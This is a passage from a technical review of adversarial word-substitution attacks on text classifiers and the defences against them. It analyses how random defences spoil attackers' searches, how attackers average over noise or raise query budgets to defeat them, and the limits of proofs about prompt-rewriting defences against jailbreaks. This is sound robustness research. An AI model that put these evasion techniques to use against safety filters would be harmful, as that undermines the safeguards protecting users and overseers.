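The first row matters most for the conjecture, because that detector measures how densely natural texts of the predicted class fill the region around an embedding. It catches half as many adversarial texts once they have moved away from the boundary. It still does better than chance, since a random detector limited to 10% false alarms would catch only 10% of adversarial texts, and its ranking score of 81.5 is far above chance. Yin and colleagues are too harsh in calling the result worse than a random guess, because they compare it with a detector that flags half of all texts.

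But the second row undermines that remaining success, because a detector that uses only the classifier's confidence, with no model of where natural texts lie, does equally well in both conditions. Yin and colleagues suggest that density methods merely approximate this confidence. They set the 0.9 threshold so that extended attacks and natural texts would have about the same average confidence, yet confidence still separates the two groups, so their distributions must differ. Even the extended attacks therefore retain some of the boundary effect. The density detector does better on inference problems, ranking extended TextFooler examples correctly 79.6% of the time, compared with 75.1% for confidence.

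ADDMU's steadier results give the conjecture more support. ADDMU scores a text by how much the prediction varies when it masks random words and when it switches off random parts of the network. Extended attacks still look suspicious, so confident wrong answers seem to be less stable than confident right ones. One would expect this of points off the manifold, where the classifier had no training examples, but also of points on the manifold where the boundary is badly placed.

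In many of the texts that ADDMU missed, the attack had changed the true sentiment, so they were not adversarial examples. One attack, BAE, changed "a bright sheen" to "a bad sheen" in a sentence about new films, which reverses the opinion. People relabelled the BAE texts from SST-2 and found that the sentiment had changed in 59.7% of those ADDMU missed and 13.6% of those it caught. Texts whose sentiment changed belong on the manifold of the other class, so a detector should pass them. For TextFooler, the sentiment had changed in 36.0% of the missed texts. ADDMU missed about a third of TextFooler's texts, so if that percentage is representative, roughly a fifth of all TextFooler's texts kept their meaning, fooled the classifier and passed the detector as natural.

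### Fluent texts that still fool the classifier

Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a language model, so the perplexity detector in the table tests whether the wording looks unnatural. Its success depends heavily on the attack. On AG News it caught 76.1% of TextFooler's texts but only 30.9% of BAE's, because BAE chooses words to which a masked language model assigns high probability. The density detector caught about 96% of both. A text can read normally and still have an unusual embedding, so the fluency of an adversarial text isn't enough to refute the conjecture.

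Even so, attackers can do much better on fluency than the usual attacks suggest. Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *TEXTGRAD*, present a white-box attack that optimises it directly. The attack gives each possible substitution a probability, samples sentences, and uses gradients to adjust the probabilities. Its loss has two parts. The first is

max(0, score of the original label − highest score of any other label),

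which falls to zero once the label flips. The second is the increase in a masked language model's loss at the altered words, so the attack pays a price for every word that looks out of place.

| Attack on BERT, SST-2 | Success rate (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 82.8 | 431 |
| BERT-Attack | 86.4 | 411 |
| BAE | 86.6 | 287 |
| TextGrad | 93.5 | 266 |

TextGrad is the most successful and most fluent of these attacks. If unnatural wording fooled the classifier, TextGrad's penalty on such wording should have made it less successful. The comparison doesn't include the perplexity of the original sentences, though, so it is unclear how close TextGrad comes to natural writing. A fluent substitution can also change the meaning, as "bad sheen" did. Hou and colleagues did find in a human evaluation that TextGrad's texts were better than BAE's.

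The penalty makes TextGrad the closest so far to an attack that tries to stay on the manifold, since the detectors described above use a masked language model to model the manifold. But the penalty constrains the words, not the classifier's embedding. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) separates the two in its theory of paraphrase attacks. The attacker uses a proxy model to keep the new text close in meaning to the original, while trying to move the target model's embedding across the boundary. The embedding need not leave the region of natural texts.

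Natural texts also differ greatly in how easily small edits move them. *SALMAN* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) ranks the texts in a dataset by comparing distances between neighbours at a model's first layer with distances at its last. If d₁ and d₂ are these distances for a pair of texts and γ = d₂/d₁, a text's score is the average of γ³ + γ⁻³ over its neighbours. The score is high when the model moves similar texts far apart or different ones close together.

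They then made equally large random deletions, insertions and swaps in the 1% of texts with the lowest scores and the 1% with the highest. For BERT on SST-2, the cosine similarity between the embeddings before and after the edits was 0.991 for the stable texts and 0.871 for the fragile ones, which correspond to angles of about 8 and 29 degrees. The gap was much smaller for RoBERTa, with similarities of 0.999 and 0.990.

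Every text in that ranking started as a natural text, so a text can be fragile without lying off the manifold. This also suggests a limit to Nguyen and Luu's control, in which random swaps barely changed the overall distribution of distances. A small group of fragile reviews could have moved a long way without visibly changing that distribution. Cheng and colleagues did not measure whether the fragile texts moved along the manifold or away from it.

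### A test that could settle it

With images, researchers searched a generator's outputs and found adversarial examples there every time. The equivalent for text would be an attack on real words that pays for distance as well as for failure, minimising

attack loss + λ · d_A(t′),

where t′ is the embedding of the altered text, d_A is its distance from one learned manifold, and λ sets the price of leaving it. A second generator, trained separately on other texts and preferably of a different type, would then measure the distances of the successful examples. Otherwise, the attack might only have exploited gaps in the first generator.

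The comparison group should include natural texts that the classifier is as unsure about as the adversarial ones, to remove the effect of closeness to the decision boundary, and human readers should check that the altered texts keep their labels. If many successful adversarial examples fell within the normal range of distances measured with the second generator, the conjecture would be false as a general claim about text, and TMD's results would reflect how the usual attacks work. If the attack's success rate fell steeply as λ rose, the conjecture would have much better support than it has now, although a stronger search might still find examples this one missed.

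## Whether the defences remove perturbations or hinder the attacker's search

Even if adversarial texts lie off the manifold, a defence may work for some reason other than moving them back onto it. TMD draws new random candidates every time it classifies a text, and DiffuseDef adds new random noise, so the same text gets a slightly different score from one query to the next. TextFooler and similar attacks rely on these scores to decide which words to change. A random defence might therefore undo the attacker's changes, or it might leave adversarial texts as effective as before and only make them harder to find, in which case an attacker who searches for longer will find them.

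Hoang and colleagues, who built AdvFooler, point out that a model could defeat every attack that uses confidence scores by returning the same score for every text. Such a model would still give each adversarial text the same wrong label as before, because a constant score doesn't remove the perturbation.

### How noise spoils a ranking

Suppose that, when TextFooler ranks the words of a text, deleting "contrived" lowers the score by 0.03 more than deleting "totally" does, and that the defence adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every score. The noise in the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √2, or about 0.071. With one query each, the attack puts the two words in the right order with probability

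Φ(0.03 / 0.071) = Φ(0.42) ≈ 0.66,

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. Tossing a coin would give 0.50. If the attacker queries each version 25 times and averages the scores, the noise shrinks by a factor of five and the probability rises to Φ(2.12), or about 0.98.

The common test rules don't allow the attacker enough queries to do this. For a typical AG News item, ranking the 44 words with 25 queries each takes 1,100 of the 2,200 queries allowed, and trying 50 substitutes for the top word at the same rate takes another 1,250. The attack runs out of queries before it has tested all the substitutes for that word, so the noise looks like robustness because of the query limit.

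Li and colleagues set this limit in the 2021 benchmark because almost no model stays accurate under massive querying. They based it on greedy attacks, which replace each word at most once and so need about one query per candidate. The limit allows little more than that, which is enough against a model that always gives the same answer to the same input. TextFooler used only 317 queries on average against undefended BERT. Genetic and swarm searches usually fool a model more often when they have enough time, but they performed poorly under the limit.

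Noise also affects which substitute the attack chooses. If 50 candidates have no effect, the one with the most favourable noise will still appear to lower the score by about 0.11, and the attack may keep it.

However, too much noise helps the attacker, because an attack normally stops at the first wrong label. If noise alone causes a text to be misclassified 1% of the time, 100 queries will produce at least one error 63% of the time. When Hoang and colleagues applied RanMASK's random masking to an ordinary BERT, with a single masked copy per query, accuracy under attack on AG News fell to zero.

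### AdvFooler: noise without repair

AdvFooler adds random noise to the hidden states at every layer and makes no attempt to clean them. Its stated purpose is to mislead the attacker. Let h and h̃ be the hidden states of a text with and without a given word, and let g be the rest of the network, which turns a hidden state into the score of the correct label. If the noise is small, the word's importance I becomes

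I_new ≈ I + ∇g(h)·v₁ − ∇g(h̃)·v₂,

where v₁ and v₂ are independent noise vectors with variance ν in each coordinate. I_new is then normally distributed with mean I and variance ν(‖∇g(h)‖² + ‖∇g(h̃)‖²). (The paper prints the norms without the squares, but the variance requires them.) In one news item, "Airlines" was the most important word without noise, and "Yesterday" took its place with noise.

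The table compares AdvFooler with TMD, using BERT under TextFooler.

| Defence | AG News, accuracy | AG News, queries | IMDB, accuracy | IMDB, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8 | 317 | 11.9 | 439 |
| AdvFooler | 50.1 | 701 | 49.1 | 2,759 |
| TMD | 51.6 | 745 | 45.1 | 2,736 |

The last two rows are almost the same, although AdvFooler has no generator and no model of where natural texts lie. Noise alone can evidently produce gains of the same size, though this doesn't prove that TMD works by adding noise. TMD did somewhat better with RoBERTa on IMDB, where it kept 56.0% under BERT-Attack, compared with 49.4% for AdvFooler.

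Because the mean of I_new is the original importance, an attacker can recover the original ranking by averaging over enough queries. Hoang and colleagues tested this with a version of TextFooler that averages over the noise. On AG News with the usual query limit, AdvFooler's accuracy rose from 50.1% to 70.2%, because the attack ran out of queries. With ten times the limit, accuracy fell to 41.0%, only four points above the undefended model.

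On IMDB, the same attack with ten times the limit reduced accuracy only to 41.2%, far above the undefended model's 11.9%. Perhaps the limit was still too low for such long texts, and the paper doesn't report how many draws the attack averaged. The noise may also make the model less sensitive to small shifts by averaging its answers over the region around a text. Hoang and colleagues suggest something similar when they discuss another attack.

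They conclude that averaging is of limited practical use to an attacker because it takes so many queries. That conclusion is reasonable for a service that limits queries, but an attacker with a copy of the model can run as many as time allows.

The researchers also tested AdvFooler against an attack that sees only labels. The attack first changes a text enough to flip the label, then moves it back towards the original and stops just before the label returns. Against AdvFooler, it often moved the text back too far, because a random draw of the noise had produced the wrong label. Many of the texts it returned were therefore not adversarial. When the researchers classified each returned text five more times and took the most common label, accuracy was between 79% and 86%, depending on the noise level, compared with 58% for undefended BERT.

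### TMD on finished adversarial texts

Nguyen and Luu tested TMD against PWWS, TextFooler and BERT-Attack. All three attacks rely on the model's scores, and none was adapted to the defence, so the main results can't show whether projection removed the perturbations or disrupted the search. Their best evidence against the noise explanation is still that the DCGAN version failed, even though it also drew candidates at random.

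A more direct test applies the defence to texts the attacker has already finished altering, so there is no search to disrupt. Hoang and colleagues ran such a test with HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to choose substitutions. They used it to attack the underlying model without its defence, then passed the altered texts through each defence five times and took the most common label.

| Defence | AG News | IMDB |
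|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 | 59.3 |
| TMD | 44.2 | 63.3 |
| AdvFooler | 48.3 | 77.3 |
| RanMASK | 85.3 | 84.1 |

If projection returned these texts to roughly their original embeddings, TMD should have come close to its clean accuracy of 94% on AG News. HotFlip flipped the label of about 56% of news items, and TMD's accuracy was only 6 or 7 points higher than the undefended model's. Plain noise did better than TMD on both datasets. RanMASK's result suggests that a defence can do well here, although its classifier is trained on heavily masked texts and so isn't the same underlying model.

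This is the strongest evidence that TMD mostly hinders the search, but it comes from one experiment in an appendix by the developers of a rival method. HotFlip also does not account for fluency, as Hou and colleagues note, so the original labels may no longer be correct for some of its texts. Repeating the experiment with texts from TextFooler, which TMD resists well in live attacks, would be more informative.

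HotFlip was more effective against AdvFooler when the attacker ignored the defence's noise. Accuracy on AG News was 60.8% when the attacker targeted the noisy model directly, but 48.3% when the attacker targeted the underlying model. This pattern is a warning sign of obfuscated gradients.

Randomness can nevertheless undo some finished attacks. Wang, Yifeng and He (2022), in *Detecting textual adversarial examples through randomized substitution and vote*, argue that an attacker's substitutions depend on one another, so replacing a few words with random synonyms breaks their combined effect. Their detector, which adds up the scores of several rewordings, caught more adversarial texts than earlier detectors on three datasets while keeping high accuracy on unaltered texts. This supports the idea that a random defence can remove a perturbation, at least when the attacker hasn't prepared for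 it.

### DiffuseDef's own evidence

Li and colleagues, who built DiffuseDef, report an ablation on AG News that measures accuracy under the TextFooler attack. The results at first appear to favour the explanation that the defence removes perturbations.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| FreeLB++ alone | 54.7 |
| Full DiffuseDef | 84.5 |
| One copy, no averaging | 64.2 |
| Ten copies, no denoising | 57.1 |

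Adding noise and averaging the copies without denoising them gains only 2.4 points over FreeLB++, so the denoising steps seem to account for most of the defence's improvement. These steps also add most of the random noise, however, so the ablation can't separate the effect of denoising from that of randomness. On the AG News schedule, the fresh noise from five steps has a combined size of about 0.086, before later steps remove part of it, while the noise added at the start has a size of only 0.01.

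Averaging ten copies raises accuracy by 20 points, even though it reduces random variation by a factor of about three. If noise were the main protection, that reduction should have helped the attacker. The result therefore counts against the simplest version of the noise explanation, although some of the gain may come from leaving fewer chance errors for the attack to exploit.

Another result is hard to explain either way. With a single copy, accuracy rose from 58% with one denoising step to 65% with thirty, but with ten copies it apparently stayed high whatever the number of steps. At one step, the copies differ by noise of only about 0.014 per number, so their average should be very close to any one of them. It isn't clear why averaging them would make such a large difference.

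TextFooler makes 877 queries against DiffuseDef on AG News, compared with 426 against FreeLB++, and 3,174 on IMDB, compared with 784. Li and colleagues attribute the high counts of denoising methods partly to randomness, which makes vulnerable words harder to find. But query counts alone can't show whether a defence removes perturbations or hinders the search, because an attack also has to try more words against a model that is genuinely more robust.

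They also compared the importance of each text's most important word. Fewer texts had a very high value with DiffuseDef than with FreeLB++. Noise alone would tend to raise the largest value in a text, so this suggests that the model really has become less sensitive to losing a single word. However, noise can more easily hide smaller differences between words.

The distance between the hidden states of clean and adversarial texts fell by 15%, from 12.53 to 10.66, and the cosine distance fell by 23%, from 0.35 to 0.27, so most of the displacement remains. A 15% reduction seems too small to explain a 30-point gain unless most attacks are close to their limits when they succeed.

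The results by text length also suggest that randomness matters for some defences. FreeLB++ resisted almost no attacks on IMDB reviews of more than 300 tokens, as expected, because a longer text gives the attacker more options. RSMI, which combines random noise with masking, did better as texts got longer. Deleting one word from a long review changes the score very little, so noise of a given size hides the change more easily. DiffuseDef's performance declined only gradually with length.

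### The two white-box attacks

DiffuseDef kept 82% to 84% accuracy on IMDB under the black-box attacks but much less under two attacks that use gradients.

| Model | AG News, T-PGD | AG News, SemAttack | IMDB, T-PGD | IMDB, SemAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 8.8 | 41.5 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| FreeLB++ | 19.6 | 58.2 | 15.5 | 3.4 |
| DiffuseDef | 59.4 | 68.1 | 50.3 | 28.2 |

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced T-PGD in *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!*. It shifts a text's input vectors in many small gradient steps and uses BERT's word-predicting layer to turn the shifted hidden states back into words. The published version is a black-box attack because it takes gradients from the attacker's own copy of BERT and uses only the labels from the target model. Li and colleagues class it as white-box, which suggests they gave it the defended model's gradients.

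SemAttack, which Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *SemAttack*, introduced, looks for a small shift e* in the word vectors by minimising

‖e*‖ + c · g(x′),

where g is low when the altered text x′ fools the classifier and c sets the balance. After each step, it replaces words with the nearest permitted substitutes, which can be misspellings, dictionary synonyms or words that BERT represents similarly in that context. Changing "experienced" to "skilled" in a complaint about sales staff moved one classifier's rating from the most negative to the most positive.

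As published, both attacks treat the model as a fixed function and don't average over the draws of a random defence, and the DiffuseDef paper doesn't mention adding this averaging. An attack that averaged its gradients over those draws would probably do at least as well, so 28.2% is better read as an upper estimate of DiffuseDef's accuracy on IMDB under this kind of attack.

T-PGD also provides some of the best evidence for DiffuseDef. The attack doesn't rank words by score, so a defence that only spoiled rankings should lose most of its advantage. DiffuseDef still beats FreeLB++ by 40 points on AG News and 35 on IMDB under T-PGD, compared with 30 and 38 under TextFooler. Its lead falls to 10 points on AG News and 25 on IMDB under SemAttack. DiffuseDef therefore probably does more than confuse the ranking, but its noise may also have disrupted the gradients, and only an attack that averages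 them would show how much.

### Deterministic encoders and weak attacks

This objection mostly doesn't apply to contrastive encoders. They always give the same text the same score, so an attacker learns nothing new by repeating a query, and noise doesn't explain any resistance they show to TextFooler. An attacker with access to the model can also compute exact gradients.

But TextFooler may be too weak to find the adversarial examples that remain. Hou and colleagues trained BERT on texts altered by TextFooler. The resulting model is also deterministic. TextFooler's success rate on SST-2 nearly halved, to 43.6%, but TextGrad's fell by only about 12 points, to 81.8%. Testing only with TextFooler would have made the model seem far more robust than it was.

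InfoBERT, which adds a training term based on mutual information, shows the same problem. In tests by Hoang and colleagues on IMDB, it raised BERT's accuracy from 11.9% to 25.3% under TextFooler but lowered it from 59.3% to 50.3% under HotFlip. Contrastive defences have been tested against a narrow range of attacks, and the tests of CARL and CLINE included no live word-substitution attack.

This objection also applies to random defences. MAYA, an attack that paraphrases whole phrases and replaces words, reduced TMD's accuracy on AG News to 28.0%, compared with 51.6% under TextFooler. TMD was still the best of the six defences in that test, and MAYA wasn't designed to defeat it.

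### Why scores from different papers don't compare

Papers that follow the same 2021 rules report very different results even for undefended BERT. The table gives its accuracy on AG News.

| Source | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 benchmark | 19.1 | 27.2 |
| Nguyen and Luu (TMD) | 27.9 | 39.0 |
| Hoang and colleagues (AdvFooler) | 36.8 | 46.5 |
| Li and colleagues (DiffuseDef) | 10.2 | 27.1 |

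Sampling error can't explain the spread. With 1,000 texts, it is about three points either way on each figure, while the TextFooler figures for TMD and DiffuseDef differ by nearly 18 points.

The first and last rows agree almost exactly on BERT-Attack but differ by nine points on TextFooler, which suggests that the two papers ran different versions of TextFooler on similar models. BERT-Attack generates its own candidate words, while TextFooler takes them from a list of neighbouring words. The 2021 benchmark took its neighbours from GloVe, a standard set of word vectors in which opposites can be close together. Nguyen and Luu describe TextFooler as using vectors adjusted to bring synonyms together. Different lists give the attacker different words to try, even if both are limited to 50 candidates.

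Subtracting the baseline doesn't make the results comparable. Rises from 10% to 40% and from 37% to 67% are both 30 points, but they may involve attacks of different strength and texts of different difficulty. A fair comparison requires testing both defences on the same trained encoder, with the same texts and attack code.

### Substitutions that change the true label

Measuring accuracy under attack also means assuming that the original label is still correct after every substitution. Hou and colleagues warn that query-based attacks often produce ambiguous or invalid texts, some of which mislead human readers too. Li and colleagues capped the number of candidate substitutes partly because a longer list contains more words that aren't synonyms.

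The risk of changing the meaning that determines a text's label grows with each replacement. The rules allow at most 13 replacements in a typical AG News item. If each has a 2% chance of changing that meaning, 23% of texts with 13 replacements will have changed meaning (1 − 0.98¹³). A strong defence forces the attacker to make more replacements, so the attacks that succeed against it may include more invalid texts than those that succeed against an undefended model.

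Altered texts whose true label has changed can make a good classifier look worse than it is and one that ignores meaning look better. If an attack turns a favourable review into an unfavourable one and the model still labels it positive, the test counts this as a successful defence. Accuracy under attack that is very close to clean accuracy is therefore not always a sign of robustness. Human readers should check a sample of the altered texts, including those on which the model kept its label. An antonym test like the one Chen and colleagues used would show whether a defence has made the model less sensitive to changes of meaning.

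### Checks that separate the two explanations

*The Attacker Moves Second* makes the same general case for testing language-model defences. According to its title, stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. For text classifiers, an evaluator could run five checks whose results depend on how a defence works.

| Check | If the defence removes perturbations | If it hinders the search |
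|---|---|---|
| Use the same random numbers for every query | Accuracy barely changes | Accuracy falls sharply |
| Raise the query limit | Accuracy soon levels off | Accuracy keeps falling |
| Average scores over many draws | Little extra success for the attacker | Much more success |
| Compute gradients through the defence | Few new adversarial texts | Many new adversarial texts |
| Pass in texts that fooled the undefended model | Most get their original label back | Most stay misclassified |

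The check with fixed random numbers, which Liu and colleagues ran on image defences, needs a second stage, because the attacker may find a text that fools the defence only with those numbers. The evaluator should classify each successful text again with many new sets of random numbers and report how often the defence misclassifies it.

Averaging and a higher query limit belong together, as the AdvFooler results show. To order two words correctly with a probability of Φ(a), the attacker needs about

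n = 2(aσ/δ)²

queries for each, where σ is the noise in one score and δ is the difference in importance. Halving δ quadruples n. An evaluator can measure σ by sending the same text repeatedly and then choose a limit that allows enough repeats.

A defence said to remove perturbations must pass the check with ready-made texts, but passing isn't enough to show that it removes them, as Meng and colleagues' contrastive model demonstrated.

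The gradient check would be fairly easy for DiffuseDef, because its five denoising steps are ordinary network operations and an evaluator can compute exact gradients through them. The evaluator could then run SemAttack using the average of those gradients over many draws. For TMD, the evaluator would also need BPDA.

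## What can be proved about projection defences

A defence could pass all five checks and still fail against a better attack. A proof covers every attack of a given kind, including ones nobody has invented yet. Some proofs show that no defence of a certain form can work completely, and others show that no such attack can change the prediction on a given text. Both types of proof depend on conditions that text defences often don't meet.

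### The Defense Trilemma

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study defences that rewrite a prompt before a language model receives it. A continuous function f gives each prompt x a harm score, and prompts that score below a threshold τ are safe. The defence is a map D from prompts to prompts. Ideally, it would have three properties:

- It is continuous, so similar prompts get similar rewrites.
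- It leaves safe prompts unchanged: D(x) = x whenever f(x) < τ.
- It is complete: f(D(x)) < τ for every x.

Bhatt and colleagues prove that no map has all three properties if the space of prompts is connected and contains prompts on both sides of the threshold. They checked the proof by computer, using Lean.

In the simplest case, the prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, f(x) = x and τ = 0.5. D leaves every number below 0.5 unchanged, so D(x) approaches 0.5 as x approaches 0.5 from below. Because D is continuous, D(0.5) must equal 0.5. That output scores 0.5, which is not below the threshold, so D is not complete.

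The failure may be confined to that one point. For example, the map that leaves x unchanged up to 0.5 and sends every larger x to 1 − x is continuous. It turns 0.6 into 0.4 and 1 into 0, so every input above the threshold becomes safe and only 0.5 remains at the threshold. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is harmless if the model's behaviour at the threshold is benign, such as a polite refusal.

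The general argument has the same structure:

1. D leaves all safe prompts unchanged. If safe prompts get closer and closer to some limit, continuity forces D to leave the limit unchanged as well.
2. Because f is continuous, every safe prompt has a small neighbourhood that is also safe.
3. If the safe region also contained all its limits, it would be a separate piece of the space, which contradicts connectedness. So some limit z of safe prompts lies outside the safe region.
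4. The score of z can't be above τ, because z is a limit of prompts below τ, and it can't be below τ, because z is not safe. Therefore f(z) = τ, and D(z) = z by the first step.

Two stronger results limit what D can do near z. Suppose that moving a prompt by some distance changes its score by at most L times that distance, and that D stretches distances by at most a factor of K. (L and K are called Lipschitz constants.) Then

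f(D(x)) ≥ τ − L · K · (distance from x to z).

In the example, L and K are both 1, so no such defence can bring 0.6 below 0.4, and the folding map sends it to exactly 0.4. This bound limits how deep into the safe region D can push a prompt, but doesn't stop D from making the prompt safe. The other result shows that some prompts stay above the threshold, but only where the score rises much more steeply than it changes along the directions in which D moves prompts. If D moves prompts in the steepest direction, no prompt meets that condition.

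### The approximate version

A real defence usually alters safe inputs a little. Bhatt and colleagues therefore let D change the score of a safe prompt by up to ε. The change in score is then at least −ε throughout the safe region, and by continuity also at its limit z, so

f(D(z)) ≥ τ − ε.

Their claim that the impossibility survives this relaxation is too strong. With τ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the bound only guarantees that some threshold prompt still scores at least 0.4, and a score of 0.4 is safe. On the interval, let D(x) = 0.8x up to 0.5 and D(x) = 0.4 above that. This map is continuous, changes the score of each safe input by less than 0.1, and has no output above 0.4. A continuous defence can therefore be complete if it may change safe inputs slightly, and the theorem then limits only the margin by which it succeeds.

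The original theorem requires a defence to leave safe inputs exactly unchanged, so it doesn't apply to TMD or DiffuseDef. TMD replaces every embedding with a generated one, including the embeddings of unaltered texts. DiffuseDef adds noise to every text and then removes it, which also changes safe inputs.

### Why TMD's projection has to jump

TMD also fails the continuity condition. Nguyen and Luu's argument against ordinary generators applies to the projection too. The space of all embeddings is connected, so no continuous map can send it onto two or more separate clusters.

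Suppose again that the clusters lie at −1 and +1 on a line. A projection that returns the nearest cluster sends −0.01 to −1 and 0.01 to +1, so two embeddings that were 0.02 apart end up 2 apart. TMD's random draws don't smooth out this jump, because the choice of cluster involves no randomness. If an attacker moves an embedding just past the midpoint, the defence helps the attacker by replacing an ambiguous embedding with a typical one from the wrong cluster.

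An undefended classifier also has a boundary where its answer changes, so the jump is not a new kind of weakness. The projection helps if the jump lies farther from natural texts than the classifier's original boundary does. Neither theorem guarantees this, and measuring it would require knowing how often TMD picks the right cluster for attacked texts.

A connected generator avoids forcing a jump, but a projection can then return a point where the real data's density is low. In *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*, Jang, Jha and Jha (2019) proved a result about continuous generators whose random inputs come from a mixture of Gaussians. If the mixture has fewer Gaussians than the data has separate pieces, the generator's density at some point is above a certain threshold while the real data's density there is below it. This adds a minimum density to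 the connectedness argument, though that minimum may be very low.

They illustrated the problem with three datasets in the plane. They moved points 0.2 away from their curve, projected them with a search like Defense-GAN's, and measured the distance from the projected points to the originals.

| Dataset | Generator that ignores classes | One clump per class |
|---|---|---|
| Two half-moons | 0.65 | 0.15 |
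| Three spirals | 1.52 | 0.44 |
| Two circles | 0.70 | 0.18 |

Some searches started on the wrong curve and stayed there, while others ended between the curves. If the paper measures the shift and the error on the same scale, the first kind of generator left points farther from their originals than the perturbation had. Separate clumps cut the error by more than two thirds, partly because the search then starts once on each curve instead of at a random place.

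### Discrete text and changes to the model

Because text is discrete, a set of texts is not a connected space, and a continuous defence can treat "contrived" and "engineered" completely differently. Bhatt and colleagues deal with this by extending the scores of a finite set of prompts to a continuous function on a surrounding space. The theorem then applies to that space, but the threshold point z it guarantees may not correspond to any text.

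They also prove a finite version that needs no continuity. Suppose D is complete and leaves safe inputs unchanged. For any unsafe input u, D(u) is safe, so D leaves it unchanged. D therefore maps two different inputs, u and D(u), to the same output.

A projection defence is meant to merge texts, so that an altered review and its original end up with the same embedding. Merging does harm only when the two texts deserve different answers, as with the antonym pairs used to test contrastive training. Merging also means that anyone who wants to record attacks has to inspect the input before the defence processes it.

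The theorem doesn't cover contrastive training, which changes the model, and so the function f, instead of placing a map in front of it. Bhatt and colleagues list training-time alignment among the methods their results don't rule out, along with output filters and defences that reject prompts. The theorem also doesn't apply if nothing scores above the threshold. In their tests, GPT-5-Mini never scored above 0.5, so with τ = 0.5 there was no unsafe region.

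### The check in *Manifold of Failure*

Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold of Failure*, tested the bound on Llama 3 8B with three input defences: a filter for unnatural wording, a paraphraser and a rewriter that follows written principles. They arranged prompts on a 25-by-25 grid by how indirect the prompts were and how much authority they claimed, and found no violations. But the data had almost no chance of violating the bound, because harm scores can't be negative and the lower bound is already below zero at the distance between neighbouring grid cells. They estimated L at 6.75 and K at 13.14 to 22.95. Even with the smallest K, the lower bound is 0.5 − 88.7 × distance, which falls below zero at a distance of 0.006, and neighbouring cells are 0.04 apart. The share of harmful cells that stayed harmful is more informative: 76.5% with the filter, 70.0% with the paraphraser and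 27.3% with the rewriter.

Bhatt and colleagues ran a less trivial check on scores from GPT-3.5 Turbo. They simulated a smooth defence that moved prompts almost parallel to the lines of equal harm, and all three cells that the theorem predicted would stay harmful did so. On the same grid, a simulated defence that did not have to be continuous and could move each prompt up to eight cells left no harmful cells.

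### Certificates from votes over masked copies

Each certificate applies to a single text, so it is narrower than the trilemma. Randomised smoothing provides certificates for almost any classifier, even a discontinuous one. It classifies many random variations of the input and takes a vote. If the winning label leads by more than an attacker can shift the vote, the prediction can't change.

With masking, each copy of an n-word text leaves s random words visible and hides the rest. Suppose an attacker changes d words. A copy that hides all d of them is the same as before the attack, so it casts the same vote. The share of such copies is

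C(n − d, s) / C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. The winning label can lose at most the votes of the other copies, so its share falls by at most

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s).

Take a news item of 44 words with four visible in each copy, and suppose the correct label wins 95% of the vote.

| Words changed | Copies that hide every change | Lowest possible vote for the correct label |
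|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9% | 85.9% |
| 3 | 74.6% | 69.6% |
| 5 | 60.6% | 55.6% |
| 6 | 54.4% | 49.4% |

The correct label keeps its majority after any five word changes, whatever words the attacker substitutes. There are 135,751 ways to choose the four visible words, so the defender samples some of them and uses a cautious estimate of the vote. The certificate then holds with a stated confidence, such as 95%.

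Five changes is far below the 13 that the common test rules allow in such an item. To certify 13 with this formula, more than half the copies must hide all 13 changed words. That happens only if each copy shows a single word. With one word visible, 70% of copies would hide all the changed words, but with two visible, only 49% would. Few classifiers could classify a text accurately from one word.

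### MaskPure's certificates

Gietz and Kalita apply this proof to MaskPure, which refills the masks before classifying. The proof still holds if the mask-filler depends only on the visible words and always fills the same masks in the same way. They report certificates for AG News alongside those of RanMASK, which leaves the masks empty. The middle column gives the largest number of changed words that more than half the texts can withstand.

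| Method and share masked | Words certified | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RanMASK, 40% | 1 | 96.2 |
| RanMASK, 90% | 5 | 91.1 |
| MaskPure, 10% | 1 | 96.0 |
| MaskPure, 30% | 1 | 96.2 |
| MaskPure, 60% | 2 | 94.0 |
| MaskPure, 70% | 2 | 93.1 |

RanMASK certifies against five changed words at 90% masking, which fits the formula, but its accuracy is about five points lower than with light masking. MaskPure's figures are hard to reconcile with its theorem. With 10% of words masked, only 10% of the copies hide a given changed word, and the attacker might flip all the others, so the vote cannot certify even one change. At 60% masking, about 36% of copies hide both of two changed words, which is less than half, so the vote cannot certify two changes.

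Gietz and Kalita use a refined bound that multiplies Δ by β, the probability that the classifier is right on a copy of the original text in which at least one attacked position is visible. This doesn't resolve the problem, because subtracting βΔ from the vote leaves only the share of copies that are classified correctly and hide every change, which can't exceed the share that hide every change. Gietz and Kalita also estimate β as the label's overall share of the vote instead of proving a bound on it. The figures therefore shouldn't count as certificates without further explanation. MaskPure's high accuracy under attack doesn't depend on them.

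*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to large language models, arguing that earlier masking certificates were loose and slow to compute. It uses a language model to shorten the text to its most informative words, replaces random words with synonyms, discards copies whose meaning differs from the main group, and takes a vote. The certificate counts changes to the shortened text, so it doesn't cover an attacker who changes which words survive the shortening. The synonyms create another difficulty, because the masking proof relies on a hidden word having no effect on the copy, and a synonym depends on the word it replaces. CluCERT's bound is Δ times a factor between 0 and 1, so it is never looser than the masking bound and makes no allowance for this dependence.

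### SAFER's certificate for known synonyms

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) allows the attacker to change every word in the text, but only to synonyms in a table the defender knows. The defence makes copies of the text, replacing each word with a random choice from a list of up to 100 related words, and takes a vote over the copies.

The proof compares the lists of two synonyms. If they share 95% of their words, the attacker's swap affects the random replacement at most 5% of the time. For a whole text, the vote for any label shifts by at most

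q = 1 − (product of the smallest overlaps for each word),

and the prediction is certain to hold if the winning label leads the runner-up by more than 2q. This is demanding for long texts. If 200 words each had an overlap of 99%, the product would be only 13%, and no lead would be large enough.

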